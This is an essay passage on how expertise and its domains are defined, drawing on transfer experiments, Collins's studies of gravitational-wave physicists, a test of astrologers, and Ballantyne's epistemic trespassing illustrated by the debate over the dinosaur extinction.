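Charles Judd thought that people could also transfer general principles. In an experiment he reported in 1908, two groups of boys threw darts at a target under twelve inches of water. Light bends as it leaves water, so the target was not where it appeared to be. Only one group had learned about this bending, called refraction, but at first both groups did about equally well. When the experimenters reduced the depth to four inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly while the others kept missing. Judd did not report how many boys took part or what they scored.

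Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder tried a similar experiment in 1941 with ninety boys and an air gun. A third of the boys got no explanation, a third read a short account of refraction, and the rest read the same account plus a sentence saying that the error grows with depth. The boys first shot at a target under six inches of water, then at one under two inches. The table shows how many shots they needed on average before they could hit the target reliably.

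| Explanation | Six inches | Two inches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.10 | 6.03 |
| Refraction | 8.50 | 5.37 |
| Refraction and the effect of depth | 7.73 | 4.63 |

The explanations seem to have helped at both depths, and the extra sentence helped further. However, the differences were small. Only the gap of 1.40 shots at two inches, between the boys with the fullest explanation and those with none, was more than twice its standard error. All three groups also improved by about three shots from the first depth to the second. The boys given no theory had presumably worked out for themselves not to aim where the target appeared to be. The experiment modestly supports the idea that knowing a principle helps in a new case, but it does not show that people need to be taught the principle to transfer what they have learned.

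Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that the dispute has lasted so long because researchers compare very different kinds of transfer. They distinguish nine dimensions. Three concern what is transferred: how specific or general the skill is, what kind of improvement researchers measure, and how much the person has to remember without help. The other six concern how the new setting differs from the old one in field of knowledge, place, time, purpose, social situation and medium (for example, speech instead of writing).

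The boys with the air gun had to apply a general principle, but in the same room, with the same gun and for the same purpose. An adult who learned about refraction at school and remembers it twenty years later while spearing fish has transferred it much further. Barnett and Ceci conclude that substantial evidence supports transfer under some conditions, that many of the most important conditions remain untested, and that looking for a single number to measure transfer to very different situations is a mistake.

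This makes the method account harder to apply. If a skill can transfer far in one respect and hardly at all in another, its range has no single boundary. The nine dimensions also include the field of knowledge, so we need some idea of where fields begin and end before we can say how far a skill has transferred between them.

### Where a skill can form

So far the question has been how far a skill extends, but on some tasks people don't develop a skill at all. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, noticed that researchers who studied decisions often found experts unimpressive, while those who studied thinking admired them. His explanation is that the first group had mostly studied people such as clinical psychologists, who judge human behaviour, while the second had studied people such as physicists, whose problems don't change. He also listed the task features that go with good and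 poor performance.

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| the thing they judge stays the same | it keeps changing |
| they judge objects | they judge behaviour |
| they agree on what they are looking at | they disagree about it |
| the problem is fairly predictable | it is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task recurs | each case is unique |
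| they get feedback | they get none |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| they can break the problem into parts | they cannot |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

A task need not have every feature in the left column. The weather keeps changing, but meteorologists do well because they forecast it every day and soon find out whether they were right. Tasks can also move from one column to the other. Early smiths had to judge the quality of steel by eye, but modern metallurgists can measure its carbon content. Researchers have since applied the list to predictions about AI.

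*A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* supports the idea that accuracy depends heavily on the field. It combines 29 studies in which people judged something from a set of cues, as a doctor might judge how severe an illness is from its symptoms. The correlation between the judgments and the truth averaged 0.42 overall, but ranged by field from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in a group of other professions.

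The equation in the title helps to explain why. If we leave out a term for patterns that a simple weighting of the cues would miss, it is

accuracy = knowledge × predictability × consistency.

Knowledge is how closely the weights a person gives the cues match the weights that best predict the truth. Predictability is how well the cues, properly weighted, could predict the truth, and consistency is how steadily the person applies their own weights. None of the three can exceed 1. A judge with 0.9 for both knowledge and consistency reaches an accuracy of 0.73 when predictability is 0.9, but only 0.24 when it is 0.3. Even a perfect judge could not score above 0.3 when predictability is 0.3, so a low score may result from the task rather than the person.

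In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, who had long documented errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied the intuitions of firefighters, proposed two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. First, the environment must contain regular cues to what will happen. Second, the expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that the second condition depends on the first, because experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

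Roulette fails the first condition. A gambler may watch a fair wheel for thirty years and see every result within seconds, but past spins don't help predict the next one. Radiology can fail the second. Tumours leave regular traces on a scan, but a radiologist who never hears what the surgeon found cannot learn from her mistakes. An anaesthetist, by contrast, sees within minutes how a patient responds to a dose.

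On the method account, some domains we can easily name contain no skill to be expert in. "The next number at roulette" is a clear subject matter, but there is no working method for predicting it, so a gambler who has memorised a wheel's whole history has no more expertise than Gall had in reading skulls.

This conclusion may not extend to every task without feedback, because Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern intuition. In 1705 the astronomer Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return around the end of 1758. He died in 1742 and never learned that he was right. He had no practice predicting the return of comets, but he used Newton's laws, which astronomers had already checked against the motions of the planets. A well-tested theory can sometimes replace practice if it applies to the new case.

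### Historians and statisticians

The method account explains well why chess is a domain. The same kinds of position recur, players learn to recognise them, and what they learn helps much less on random boards and hardly at all with other puzzles. The account also explains why an encyclopedia page or a combination of tax law and coin tosses is not a domain, since no single skill covers either.

Drawing domains by how far a skill reaches works less well for historians. A historian of English villages after the Black Death may read court rolls in medieval Latin, compare grain prices, interpret aerial photographs of abandoned fields and use tree rings to date the timbers of a barn. These are separate skills, and most are useful elsewhere. She is clearly the person to ask why a particular village disappeared, but if each skill has its own domain, she has partial expertise in four or five domains,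 and medieval English villages are not a domain at all.

If a defender of the account credits her with a single skill of weighing historical sources against each other, her domain would include the villages of Ming China, where she cannot read the documents and does not know which officials had reason to lie about the harvest. She is reliable about England largely because of what she knows about England, so the account still needs subject matter to define her domain.

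Statisticians raise the opposite problem, because they apply one set of methods to many subjects. The same test can show whether a fertiliser raises yields or a drug lowers blood pressure, and forecasting may be a similarly general skill. The method account rightly makes statistics a domain, but it also seems to make a statistician an expert on every question her methods apply to, including whether the drug is worth taking. Ballantyne avoids this by requiring experts to have evidence as well as skill.

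In the 1950s Ronald Fisher, who had invented many of the statistical methods still in use, disputed the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. He suggested that some inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop the disease. His method was sound, since a correlation can come from a common cause. Jerome Cornfield was probably a lesser statistician than Fisher, but he had worked with cancer researchers for years and knew much more about lung cancer. He and several colleagues replied in 1959. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so a trait that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody knew of one that was.

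## A sociologist among gravitational-wave physicists: domains as communities

Cornfield learned about lung cancer partly by working with the people who studied it. The sociologist Harry Collins took that way of learning much further. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in space that Einstein's theory of relativity predicts. From the mid-1990s he went to almost every conference and workshop they held, and for about ten years he spent more time with them than with other sociologists. He could not do their calculations, help build their detectors or contribute to their papers, but he could discuss physics with them competently over dinner.

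Collins is an unusual test of the community account of domains, because he joined the group's conversation without joining its work.

### Telling Collins from a physicist

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how Collins tested his understanding of the field. A physicist in the field wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists read the two anonymous sets of answers, knowing that one was Collins's. Seven could not tell which was which, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

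The rules helped Collins. Collins and Evans (2015) explain in *Expertise Revisited I* that the questioner could not ask for any mathematics or for personal details, such as who had supervised the candidate's doctorate. The organisers also edited out obvious signs of style. So the test could show that Collins understood the field's technical talk, but not that he could do physics. Collins later wrote that he had done better than the physicist, but two votes are too few to show that, since two judges tossing coins would both have picked him a quarter of the time. The test also had no outsider for comparison, so perhaps any well-read scientist could have passed.

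In 2015 Collins took a harder test with eight new questions. One was how a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies would change if its laser were ten times as powerful. This time three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work also took the test. Markers gave each answer between one and four points, for a maximum of 32. The table shows the average scores.

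| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

Only nine people answered, but the gap in the first column is wide. The physicists rated Collins almost as highly as their own colleagues. They rated the astronomers, who worked in the same building and heard the same seminars, only slightly higher than the social scientists. "Physics" is evidently too broad a name for what the test measured. In the third column, markers with no background in the field gave everyone about the same score.

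These scores alone do not favour the community account over the others, because someone who thinks that domains are subject matters can say that Collins knew more about detectors than the astronomers did. His mistakes are more informative. One question was why physicists might build a detector underground. Collins thought the main reason was that wind changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. Physicists had accepted this view ten years earlier, but they had since found the effect to be small and now worried more about tiny ripples in the ground. Collins had been to few meetings in the meantime and had missed the change, so he marked the physicists' correct answers as wrong.

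He could have learned this from a review article published in 2011, so reading might have replaced conversation here. Reading seems less likely to have helped with a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, the pioneer who had claimed decades earlier to have detected gravitational waves. Weber now claimed that his old signals matched bursts of gamma rays from space. The paper looked respectable and appeared in a proper journal, but when Collins asked physicists in the field about it, he found that nobody but him had read it. Weber had lost so much credibility that they ignored whatever he published. An outsider who read only the literature could not have known this. Collins thinks this ability to judge whom to take seriously is the part of his expertise that has faded most. Of 45 people whose emails he saved in the first two days after the detectors picked up a signal in September 2015, he roughly knew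 only 20.

### Learning from talk

Collins and Evans's research programme, Studies of Expertise and Experience, starts from the observation that most of what experts know is tacit, so people have to pick it up from others who already know it. Collins (2018), in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, concludes that acquiring an expertise is the same thing as becoming a socialised member of a group. On this view, expertise belongs primarily to the group, and individuals acquire it by immersion.

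Immersion usually involves both working and talking, but Collins and Evans argue that an individual can learn a domain's language through talk alone. Tennis talk exists only because people play tennis, but someone who cannot hold a racket can in principle learn from players everything there is to say about the game. Such a person has interactional expertise, the ability to speak a domain's language well enough to make the technical judgments that its practitioners make. Talk alone does not give someone contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the domain's work, such as building a detector or riding a bicycle.

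Collins and Evans also draw evidence from other imitation tests, in which blind people pretending to be sighted fooled their judges much more often than sighted people pretending to be blind. Collins attributes this to the fact that blind people spend their lives among sighted people who talk about what they see, while few sighted people spend much time in conversation with blind people. He and Evans conjecture that someone with only interactional expertise could match a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They admit that they did not really believe this when they began testing it, and that it may be wrong.

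In 2000, Collins suggested to Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, that physicists did not yet understand the sources of noise well enough to go ahead with the project's detectors, which were to have arms four kilometres long. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already brought the noise down to the required level, so the longer arms would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the big detectors would need to increase the light in the instrument. It had not, and Barish conceded that the new arrangement could produce noise that the prototype had not shown, but he considered this hard engineering work, not a fundamental obstacle.

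Collins had taken his general line from a disaffected LIGO scientist, so not all the credit is his. Still, he found a relevant gap in an expert's reasoning during a live argument, which most readers of popular science could not do. He thought the decision about the design should stay with Barish, who had to answer for it, and did not conclude that he should have a say himself.

The line between the two kinds of expertise is not sharp. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) say they still cannot draw it for literary criticism, where the work is talking and writing about books. Peer reviewers are also hard to classify, since they rely mostly on interactional expertise but clearly contribute to the field. *On interactional expertise* objects that Collins stretches the category until activists, journalists and sociologists all count as equals. The argument with Barish suggests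 a stricter standard, because very few journalists could have sustained it.

Collins describes any expertise along three dimensions:

- how accomplished the individual is;
- how much exposure the individual has had to the group's tacit knowledge;
- how esoteric the expertise is, from speaking one's native language at one end to gravitational-wave physics at the other.

An expertise can move along the third dimension while the skill stays the same. Driving was esoteric when cars were new, and now nearly everyone does it. Fluent English is ordinary in England but a valued expertise in France. Collins says that almost everyone in England is an expert in English. Goldman and Grundmann would disagree, because they require an expert to be better than most people. But they could still accept that English is a domain, however many people have mastered it.

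### The astrologers

Astrologers also have teachers, textbooks, conferences and a technical language, and a beginner needs years to learn to read a chart as they do. If expertise requires only a community with tacit knowledge, astrologers are experts.

Greenberg and Ferretti (2024), in *Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?*, tested whether astrologers' expertise lets them match people to their birth charts. Six astrologers advised on the design. Participants read 50 pieces of information about a real person and then tried to pick that person's chart from a set of five. They did this for twelve people, so someone guessing at random would get 2.4 right on average. The 152 astrologers averaged 2.49, and none got more than five. More experienced astrologers did no better. Five participants who described themselves as world-class experts believed they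 had got about ten right, but they averaged 2.2.

Collins accepts that astrologers are experts in astrology and alchemists are experts in alchemy. He sets a low bar for what counts as an expertise, requiring only that a judge who has it can catch out someone who is pretending. Astrology meets this test because a layperson would soon stumble when asked what it means to have Mars in the third house. Wearing brown shoes is not an expertise, because nobody has to learn it from a group.

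Collins's reason comes from the sociology of science. It would be circular for a sociologist to explain why physicists came to reject Weber's early claims by saying that the claims were false, because the physicists were trying to find out whether they were. If only people who are right could be experts, nobody could identify the experts until the dispute had ended. Collins prefers to say that two physicists who fiercely disagree may both be experts, even though one of them is wrong.

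That is a sensible rule for a sociologist watching a dispute, but it does not help someone who wants a true answer from an expert. Miranda Vilchis argues from the cases of Wegener and Wakefield that belonging to a community is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise, and instead defines expertise as doing the representative tasks of a domain better than other people. This makes performance part of the definition again, but someone still has to decide which tasks are representative. Astrologers, for example, far outperform everyone else at explaining a chart by the rules of their tradition, but do no better than chance at matching charts to people.

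It seems best to use the community to identify what practice someone has learned, and the record to judge whether to rely on that practice. If someone trained with astrologers, a client knows which practice they learned, but Greenberg and Ferretti's results show that the client should not rely on it. Astrology is then a domain in which nobody is an expert on people's characters, although many are experts on what astrologers believe.

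The test also found a weakness that Collins could recognise without deciding who was right. Even the most experienced astrologers chose the same chart as each other only 28 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. Their shared vocabulary does little to make their judgments agree. Agreement would not have shown that they were reliable, since two followers of Gall might have read every skull alike and still been wrong.

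Collins himself needs some way to rank communities when he turns to public policy. He and Evans want to keep parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for their children's autism out of the technical debate, because these parents had not been immersed in the conversation of medical researchers. They are surely right to exclude the parents, but vaccine sceptics have a conversation of their own, and Collins and Evans assume that the researchers' conversation is the one that counts. In *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy*, Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2017) try to separate fringe science from the mainstream by how each group lives and works, without asking who is right. Fringe physicists also have journals and annual conferences. Collins reports that they tend to distrust consensus and to give every delegate's pet theory a hearing, whereas mainstream scientists balance the freedom to dissent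 against the need for some discipline. This test may work for physics, but it would not obviously exclude a school of astrology with strict doctrines and respected teachers.

### Domains as customers

People in computing often divide expertise into domains from the outside. *The logic of domains* (Ribes, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) traces this habit to early research on artificial intelligence. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built Mycin, a program that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. They asked doctors how they reached their conclusions and turned the answers into if-then rules. Then they removed the medical rules and kept the reasoning procedure, which they called eMycin, for "empty Mycin". Other researchers filled it with rules about lung function, psychiatric drugs and structural engineering.

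Emptying the program was difficult. Its designers had meant to keep medicine separate from reasoning, but they found references to "the patient" and pieces of medical knowledge scattered through the code.

By the 1990s this way of dividing things up had spread to American science policy. An influential 1992 report urged computer scientists to work on problems from other fields. In 2016 the National Science Foundation invited statisticians, mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists to develop the foundations of data science. "Domain scientists", such as chemists or climate researchers, were to keep them in touch with real-world problems. Here, a domain is a group that a supposedly general technique is meant to serve. The statisticians did not count as a domain, although they have as much training and tacit knowledge as chemists.

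Ribes and colleagues also notice that people in computing use "domain" for three things and don't always distinguish them. With Mycin, it could mean infectious disease, the doctors who treat it, or the rules in the program. The first is a subject matter and the second a community, so this usage mixes two accounts of domains that philosophers would like to keep separate. This does little harm while the same doctors treat the same diseases. It matters more when several groups claim one subject, or when no group has yet formed around it.

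### When a group becomes a domain

New fields are awkward for the community account, because their founders had no community to join. Weber built the first gravitational-wave detectors before any group of people knew how. Collins could say that Weber already belonged to other groups, such as physicists and engineers, and that the new expertise came into being as others joined him. But then people must have worked on gravitational waves for a time before the domain existed, and the account has no criterion for when the domain began.

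Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, propose a way to measure when a field forms, using a network that links scientists who have written a paper together. A field starts as many small, separate clusters. Later, chains of co-authorship connect most of its authors in one large cluster. They take this as a sign that the authors now share questions, concepts and methods. It happened at very different sizes in the nine fields they studied, so a field has no set minimum size. The large cluster formed at 18 authors for research on H5N1 influenza, 915 for string theory and 6,285 for sustainability science.

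In most fields the links also grow faster than the membership. If a field has *N* authors, the number of links is roughly proportional to *N*^α, and the average number of links per author to *N*^(α − 1). For sustainability science α is 1.27, so when the number of authors grows tenfold, the average author has almost twice as many links as before. In earlier work Bettencourt and Kaiser found one exception, cold fusion, the discredited claim that nuclear fusion can occur near room temperature. Its α was about 1, so its authors did not become better connected as their numbers grew. One case cannot show that bad science fails to hold a community together. Drawing such a network also requires first deciding which papers belong to the field.

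To assess an individual, Collins and Evans suggest asking how long the person has spent in conversation with the core group, and whether they can tell which publications the group takes seriously. They set no minimum time, and their examples range from a year or two of fieldwork to a lifetime. Both questions make sense only if there is a core group. In a young field such as AI safety research, rival groups may each regard themselves as the core and ignore the others' papers.

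Someone also has to decide which communities a practical question belongs to, as judges do when they ask whether a method is accepted in its field. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, radioactive rain fell on hill sheep farms in Cumbria, in northern England. Government scientists treated the problem as a question about how long the radioactive substances would last and how they would behave in soil and plants. That left out the farmers, who knew how the sheep lived and grazed. Collins and colleagues think the scientists should have treated it as a question about sheep farming on radioactive pasture, which would have made the farmers experts on part of it.

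They would give such choices to a group they call the Owls, made up of practitioners from the relevant domain and social scientists who understand how science works. But whoever appoints the Owls must already know which domain is relevant, and the scientists in Cumbria had got that wrong.

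## The dinosaur extinction: a field fixed by one question

If the government scientists in Cumbria had started by asking which farms could safely sell lamb, they might have seen sooner that they needed the farmers. On Ballantyne's version of the question account, a field is "fixed by a set of questions or topics" and can be much narrower than a university department. Fields can also share questions. Biochemists and molecular biologists, for example, study some of the same processes inside cells but approach them differently.

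On his account, experts need enough evidence and skill to address their field's questions, but they don't need answers to all of them. Some questions may still be open, and two experts may disagree.

A cross-cutting question, or hybridized question in Ballantyne's terms, can arise in three ways:

- the necessary evidence comes from two or more fields;
- the skills for evaluating the evidence come from two or more fields;
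- both the evidence and the skills do.

A question can also become interdisciplinary over time. Until the 1980s, philosophers mostly studied free will through analysis and thought experiments. Since then, neuroscientists have reported brain activity that seems to come before conscious choices, so laboratory evidence now bears on whether people have free will.

One of Ballantyne's examples is the question of what caused the Cretaceous-Paleogene extinction. About 66 million years ago, an estimated three-quarters of all species died out, including every dinosaur except the birds. Ballantyne only mentions the case, but its history shows how specialists from different fields came to share a question.

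### From a clay layer to a crater

In the 1970s the geologist Walter Alvarez was studying limestone near Gubbio in Italy. A thin layer of clay there separates rock full of Cretaceous plankton fossils from rock in which most of those species are missing. Alvarez wanted to know how long the clay had taken to settle. His father Luis, a physicist, thought they could find out from the amount of meteorite dust in it, because this dust falls at a fairly steady rate.

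According to EBSCO, Luis Alvarez suggested a chemical analysis because meteorite dust is hard to tell from ordinary clay. Two nuclear chemists at Berkeley, Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, measured 28 elements in the clay and the surrounding limestone. All had similar abundances throughout except iridium, a metal that is rare in the earth's crust because most of it sank into the core. The clay held far too much iridium to have come from a steady fall of dust, so the method could not date the layer.

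The four researchers published their explanation in 1980, in *Extraterrestrial cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary extinction*. Iridium rose to about 30 times its background level in Italy, 160 times in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand, exactly at the layer where the plankton died out. They ruled out a nearby supernova as the source, as well as a pause in ordinary sediment that would have left the cosmic dust undiluted. They concluded that an asteroid about 10 kilometres across had struck the earth and thrown up enough dust to stop photosynthesis, causing food chains to collapse.

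The chemists could have measured iridium in any lump of clay, but they had no reason to choose one from the layer that palaeontologists knew marked the extinction, and the palaeontologists had no reason to look for iridium there.

The team did not know where the asteroid had landed. In the late 1970s, geophysicists looking for oil had noticed a ring buried under Mexico's Yucatán peninsula, but geologists did not identify it as the crater until 1991. By then, debris at other sites had pointed them to the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean. The crater, called Chicxulub, is about 180 to 200 kilometres wide.

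*The Chicxulub Asteroid Impact and Mass Extinction at the Cretaceous-Paleogene Boundary* (Schulte, Alegret and colleagues, 2010) reviewed the evidence from more than 350 sites and found that the layer of debris gets thinner with distance from the crater. Most of the 41 authors worked in earth science, but others came from a tsunami engineering laboratory, a climate laboratory, a petroleum institute and a company that makes laboratory instruments.

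| Distance from Chicxulub | What lies at the boundary |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 km | 1 to 80 metres of debris, and over 100 metres of broken rock inside the crater |
| 500 to 1,000 km | Centimetres to metres of droplets and sediment that fast-moving water left behind |
| 1,000 to 5,000 km | 2 to 10 centimetres of droplets under a thin layer rich in iridium |
| Over 5,000 km | 2 to 5 millimetres of reddish clay |

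The contents of the debris also match the crater. For example, zircon crystals from the layer in Haiti and North America are about 545 million years old, and so is rock from beneath Chicxulub.

### How the specialists corrected one another

Gerta Keller, who studies the fossils of microscopic sea creatures, argued with her colleagues that the Chicxulub impact happened about 300,000 years too early to have caused the extinction. At sites in Mexico, thick beds of sandstone separate the droplets from the iridium layer above them. If the sand had built up slowly on the sea floor, the droplets would be much older than the extinction, and a second impact or volcanic eruptions would have to be the cause.

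Schulte and colleagues used evidence from several fields to argue that the sand settled very quickly, after the impact set off tsunamis and underwater landslides. The beds have the structure of rapid deposits and show no sign that animals colonised the sea floor while the sand was settling. They also contain the shells of shallow-water creatures, which could have lived there only if the sea level had changed by more than 500 metres unrealistically fast. Deep-sea sediments that record regular changes in the earth's orbit show no gap of 300,000 years.

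Reading the microfossils was well within Keller's expertise, but her conclusion also depended on how fast sand builds up, which sedimentologists could check. Palaeontologists could check the physicists' idea too. If dust had darkened the sky, animals that depended on living plants or plankton should have suffered more than those that fed on dead matter. Palaeontologists found broadly this pattern on land and at sea.

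The specialists could correct one another because they were studying the same thin layer of rock, and a claim in one field had consequences that people in another could look for. Nobody could repeat the extinction, but unlike an AI catastrophe, it had already happened and left evidence at hundreds of sites.

Volcanoes were a serious alternative to the asteroid as an explanation. The Deccan Traps in India erupted for about a million years, before and after the extinction. *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability* attributes most mass extinctions of the past 540 million years to eruptions of this kind, so a geologist in 1980 had good reason to suspect one here. In reply, Schulte and colleagues compared how fast each source released sulphur. They estimated that the impact released 100 to 500 billion tonnes within minutes, while the volcanoes released 0.05 to 0.5 billion tonnes a year.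 The volcanoes would have needed between 200 and 10,000 years to match the impact, but sulphur particles stay in the upper air for only a few years.

Later work has narrowed the dispute but not ended it. *Terrestrial evidence for volcanogenic sulfate-driven cooling event*, published in 2024, still calls the two causes "fiercely contested". But the cooling it describes came about 30,000 years before the extinction, which seems too early to have triggered it. Westerhold, Dallanave and colleagues (2025), in *Earth orbital rhythms links timing of Deccan trap volcanism phases*, link phases of the eruptions to changes in the climate, but an asteroid could still have caused the extinction. *Darkness and body size shaped end-Cretaceous marine extinction patterns*, published in 2026, describes the evidence that the impact triggered the extinction at sea as "overwhelming".

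How the impact killed so many species is much less certain. In 2010 Schulte and colleagues thought sulphur could have cooled the earth's surface by up to 10°C, and that the heat from falling debris was too weak to set forests alight. *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction* (Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues, 2025) gives sulphur a smaller role. *Heat-trapping asteroid dust may have incinerated the dinosaurs within hours* (Riddle, 2026) reports that fine dust may have trapped enough heat to kill the dinosaurs almost at once.

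"What caused the extinction?" therefore covers at least two questions. A museum visitor can rely on the specialists about what hit the earth and when, but should treat any account of how the dinosaurs died as provisional.

### When specialists should be less confident

Ballantyne defines an epistemic trespasser as an expert in one field who passes judgment in another without the necessary competence. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested such treatments and found they did not work as advertised. Ballantyne thinks trespassing is more common and harder to notice when specialists answer a hybridized question from within their own field.

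For such cases, Ballantyne proposes that experts who accept a proposition *p* have reason to lower their confidence in it if they recognise that they lack another field's evidence about *p* or the skills to evaluate that evidence. The exception is when they have reason to accept a defence, meaning a reason to think they have broken no rule of good judgment. He leaves open how far they should lower their confidence.

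The principle does not require people to consider all the available evidence. A mechanic who has run a quick, reliable test on an engine can ignore a second test that would take hours. But people who recognise that a question is hybridized have reason to doubt that their own field's resources are enough to answer it.

Ballantyne considers three defences:

- D1: the other field has no relevant evidence or skills.
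- D2: the expert's own evidence conclusively establishes *p*.
- D3: the expert's own skills transfer to the other field.

He uses D1 himself against astrologers, but thinks it can rarely be used because outsiders struggle to tell a worthless field from one they do not understand. Without palaeontologists' fossils, nobody would have known that the iridium coincided with an extinction, yet Luis Alvarez later dismissed palaeontologists as more like stamp collectors than scientists.

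A problem for D2 is that other well-informed people still disagree, which would need explaining if someone's evidence had settled the matter. In 1980, the iridium was strong evidence that something had hit the earth but much weaker evidence that the impact had killed the dinosaurs.

Ballantyne expects D3 to be among the most common defences, and he doubts it because of the research on transfer. In one study he cites, the psychologist Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high-school students conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington. Specialists in American history did best, and the other historians did better than the students, so a historian's skill with sources evidently transfers in part. But even a skill that transfers perfectly does not supply the other field's evidence, and trespassers usually have no record in the new field to show that the transfer worked.

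An expert without a defence can learn the other field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did with the neuroscience of free will, or give confident answers only to narrower questions. For example, a chemist can confidently report how much iridium is in the clay. She can also say that if the layer and the extinction date from the same time, an impact is a likely cause.

Ballantyne also suggests that experts collaborate with someone from the other field who can test their answer. He calls this an easement, the legal term for a right to use another person's land. The 1980 paper only partly fits this description because its authors were a physicist, a geologist and two chemists, with no palaeontologist to warn them if they had misread the fossil record.

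*Friend or Foe?* (2024) objects that some important discoveries depended on trespassers. Ballantyne can mostly accept this, because he distinguishes investigating a question from holding a confident opinion about it. Luis Alvarez could study the clay without violating Ballantyne's principle.

### Outside which field?

Trespassers must be outside some field, but Ballantyne's definition makes it hard to say which one. The difficulty arises in five steps:

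1. Any set of questions fixes a field, however small the set.
2. "What caused the Cretaceous-Paleogene extinction?" is a set of one question, just as it makes a subject matter on Lewis's definition. So it fixes a field, which we can call extinction studies.
3. The evidence and skills of a field are those that its questions require. Iridium, microfossils and craters are therefore all part of extinction studies.
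4. A physicist who says that an asteroid caused the extinction is answering a question in extinction studies with only some of the evidence.
5. He is therefore an under-equipped member of that field. He has not come in from outside with a question that belongs to someone else.

Ballantyne could reply that the physicist is still outside his own field of expertise, which is physics. But then a palaeontologist who has studied the extinction all her life and knows no chemistry is a trespasser in the same sense, and so is a tax adviser with a theory about dinosaurs. Calling someone an outsider would then mean only that they are an expert in something and not good enough at answering the question at hand.

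The idea of a hybridized question has the same trouble. The extinction question needs the resources of several fields if we start from a list that includes geology and palaeontology, but of only one if the list includes extinction studies. Every question fixes a field of its own, so whether any question counts as hybridized depends on which fields we start with.

We could avoid this by counting only established disciplines as fields. Luis Alvarez would then be a physicist who crossed into palaeontology, which is how most people would describe him. But palaeontology is established because it has departments, journals and a way of training newcomers. If those define the field, we have moved to the community account, and a set of questions no longer fixes a field. Ballantyne would also have to give up his claim that a field can be much narrower than a discipline.

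A better reply is that borders between fields aren't essential, because people can trespass simply by judging a question without the evidence or skills it requires. Restated without fields, Ballantyne's principle is that people who accept *p*, and recognise that they lack evidence or skills they would need to judge it reliably, have reason to lower their confidence in it. This keeps most of what is useful in his advice. For example, Keller's group needed to know how fast the sandstone had formed, whether or not sedimentology counts as a separate field.

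The revised principle is harder to use than it looks, because people must know what evidence they are missing. In 1975 palaeontologists did not know that iridium mattered, so they could not have listed it among the evidence they lacked. But they could have asked meteorite researchers about the boundary clay. The names of fields help us find people who may know something relevant that we have not thought of.

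In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley similarly argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that this alone does not justify them. Trespassers must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking other people's opinions and the shape of the debate very seriously. Collins had learned something like this when he discovered that physicists ignored Weber's 1996 paper.

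On Ballantyne's definition, it is also possible that none of the 41 researchers who wrote the 2010 review was an expert on the extinction question. Perhaps none of them could evaluate the zircons, the plankton and the climate models equally well. The group came much closer to meeting his two conditions than any member did, so a field fixed by one question may have reliable answers without any individual experts. But the palaeontologist David Archibald and more than twenty colleagues replied that the group lacked specialists on dinosaurs and other land vertebrates, and argued that the extinction had several causes.

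### Neighbouring fields

Jamie Watson criticises Ballantyne for treating domains as isolated territories whose owners should be suspicious of any visitor. Watson thinks most expert domains are more like adjoining farms, where a neighbour may come over to mention a failed crop and knows enough about farming to be worth listening to.

Domains can overlap, or one can lie inside another. Haematologists treat diseases of the blood, and oncologists treat cancer. Leukaemia is both, and a third speciality, haematology-oncology, has grown out of the two and overlaps with both. A doctor who trains in it is not trespassing when she treats leukaemia, although her predecessors might have needed a colleague's help.

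This example suggests how a hybridized question can become an ordinary one. Many patients had diseases that fell between the two specialities, so it was worth training doctors to treat them, and each new patient gave those doctors more practice. People have worked together on the extinction question for more than forty years, but they are still geologists, chemists or palaeontologists rather than members of a new profession, perhaps because there was only one such extinction and most of their skills are useful elsewhere.

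In Watson's main case, the attending physician, a haematologist responsible for a patient's overall care, asks an oncologist for advice. The oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant. The haematologist rejects this advice because she knows that the patient cannot absorb food properly and would not be well enough nourished for the transplant. Watson thinks she is right to overrule a cancer specialist about the treatment of cancer. She does not need any of Ballantyne's three defences, because the two doctors share a general understanding of medicine and she knows more about the patient.

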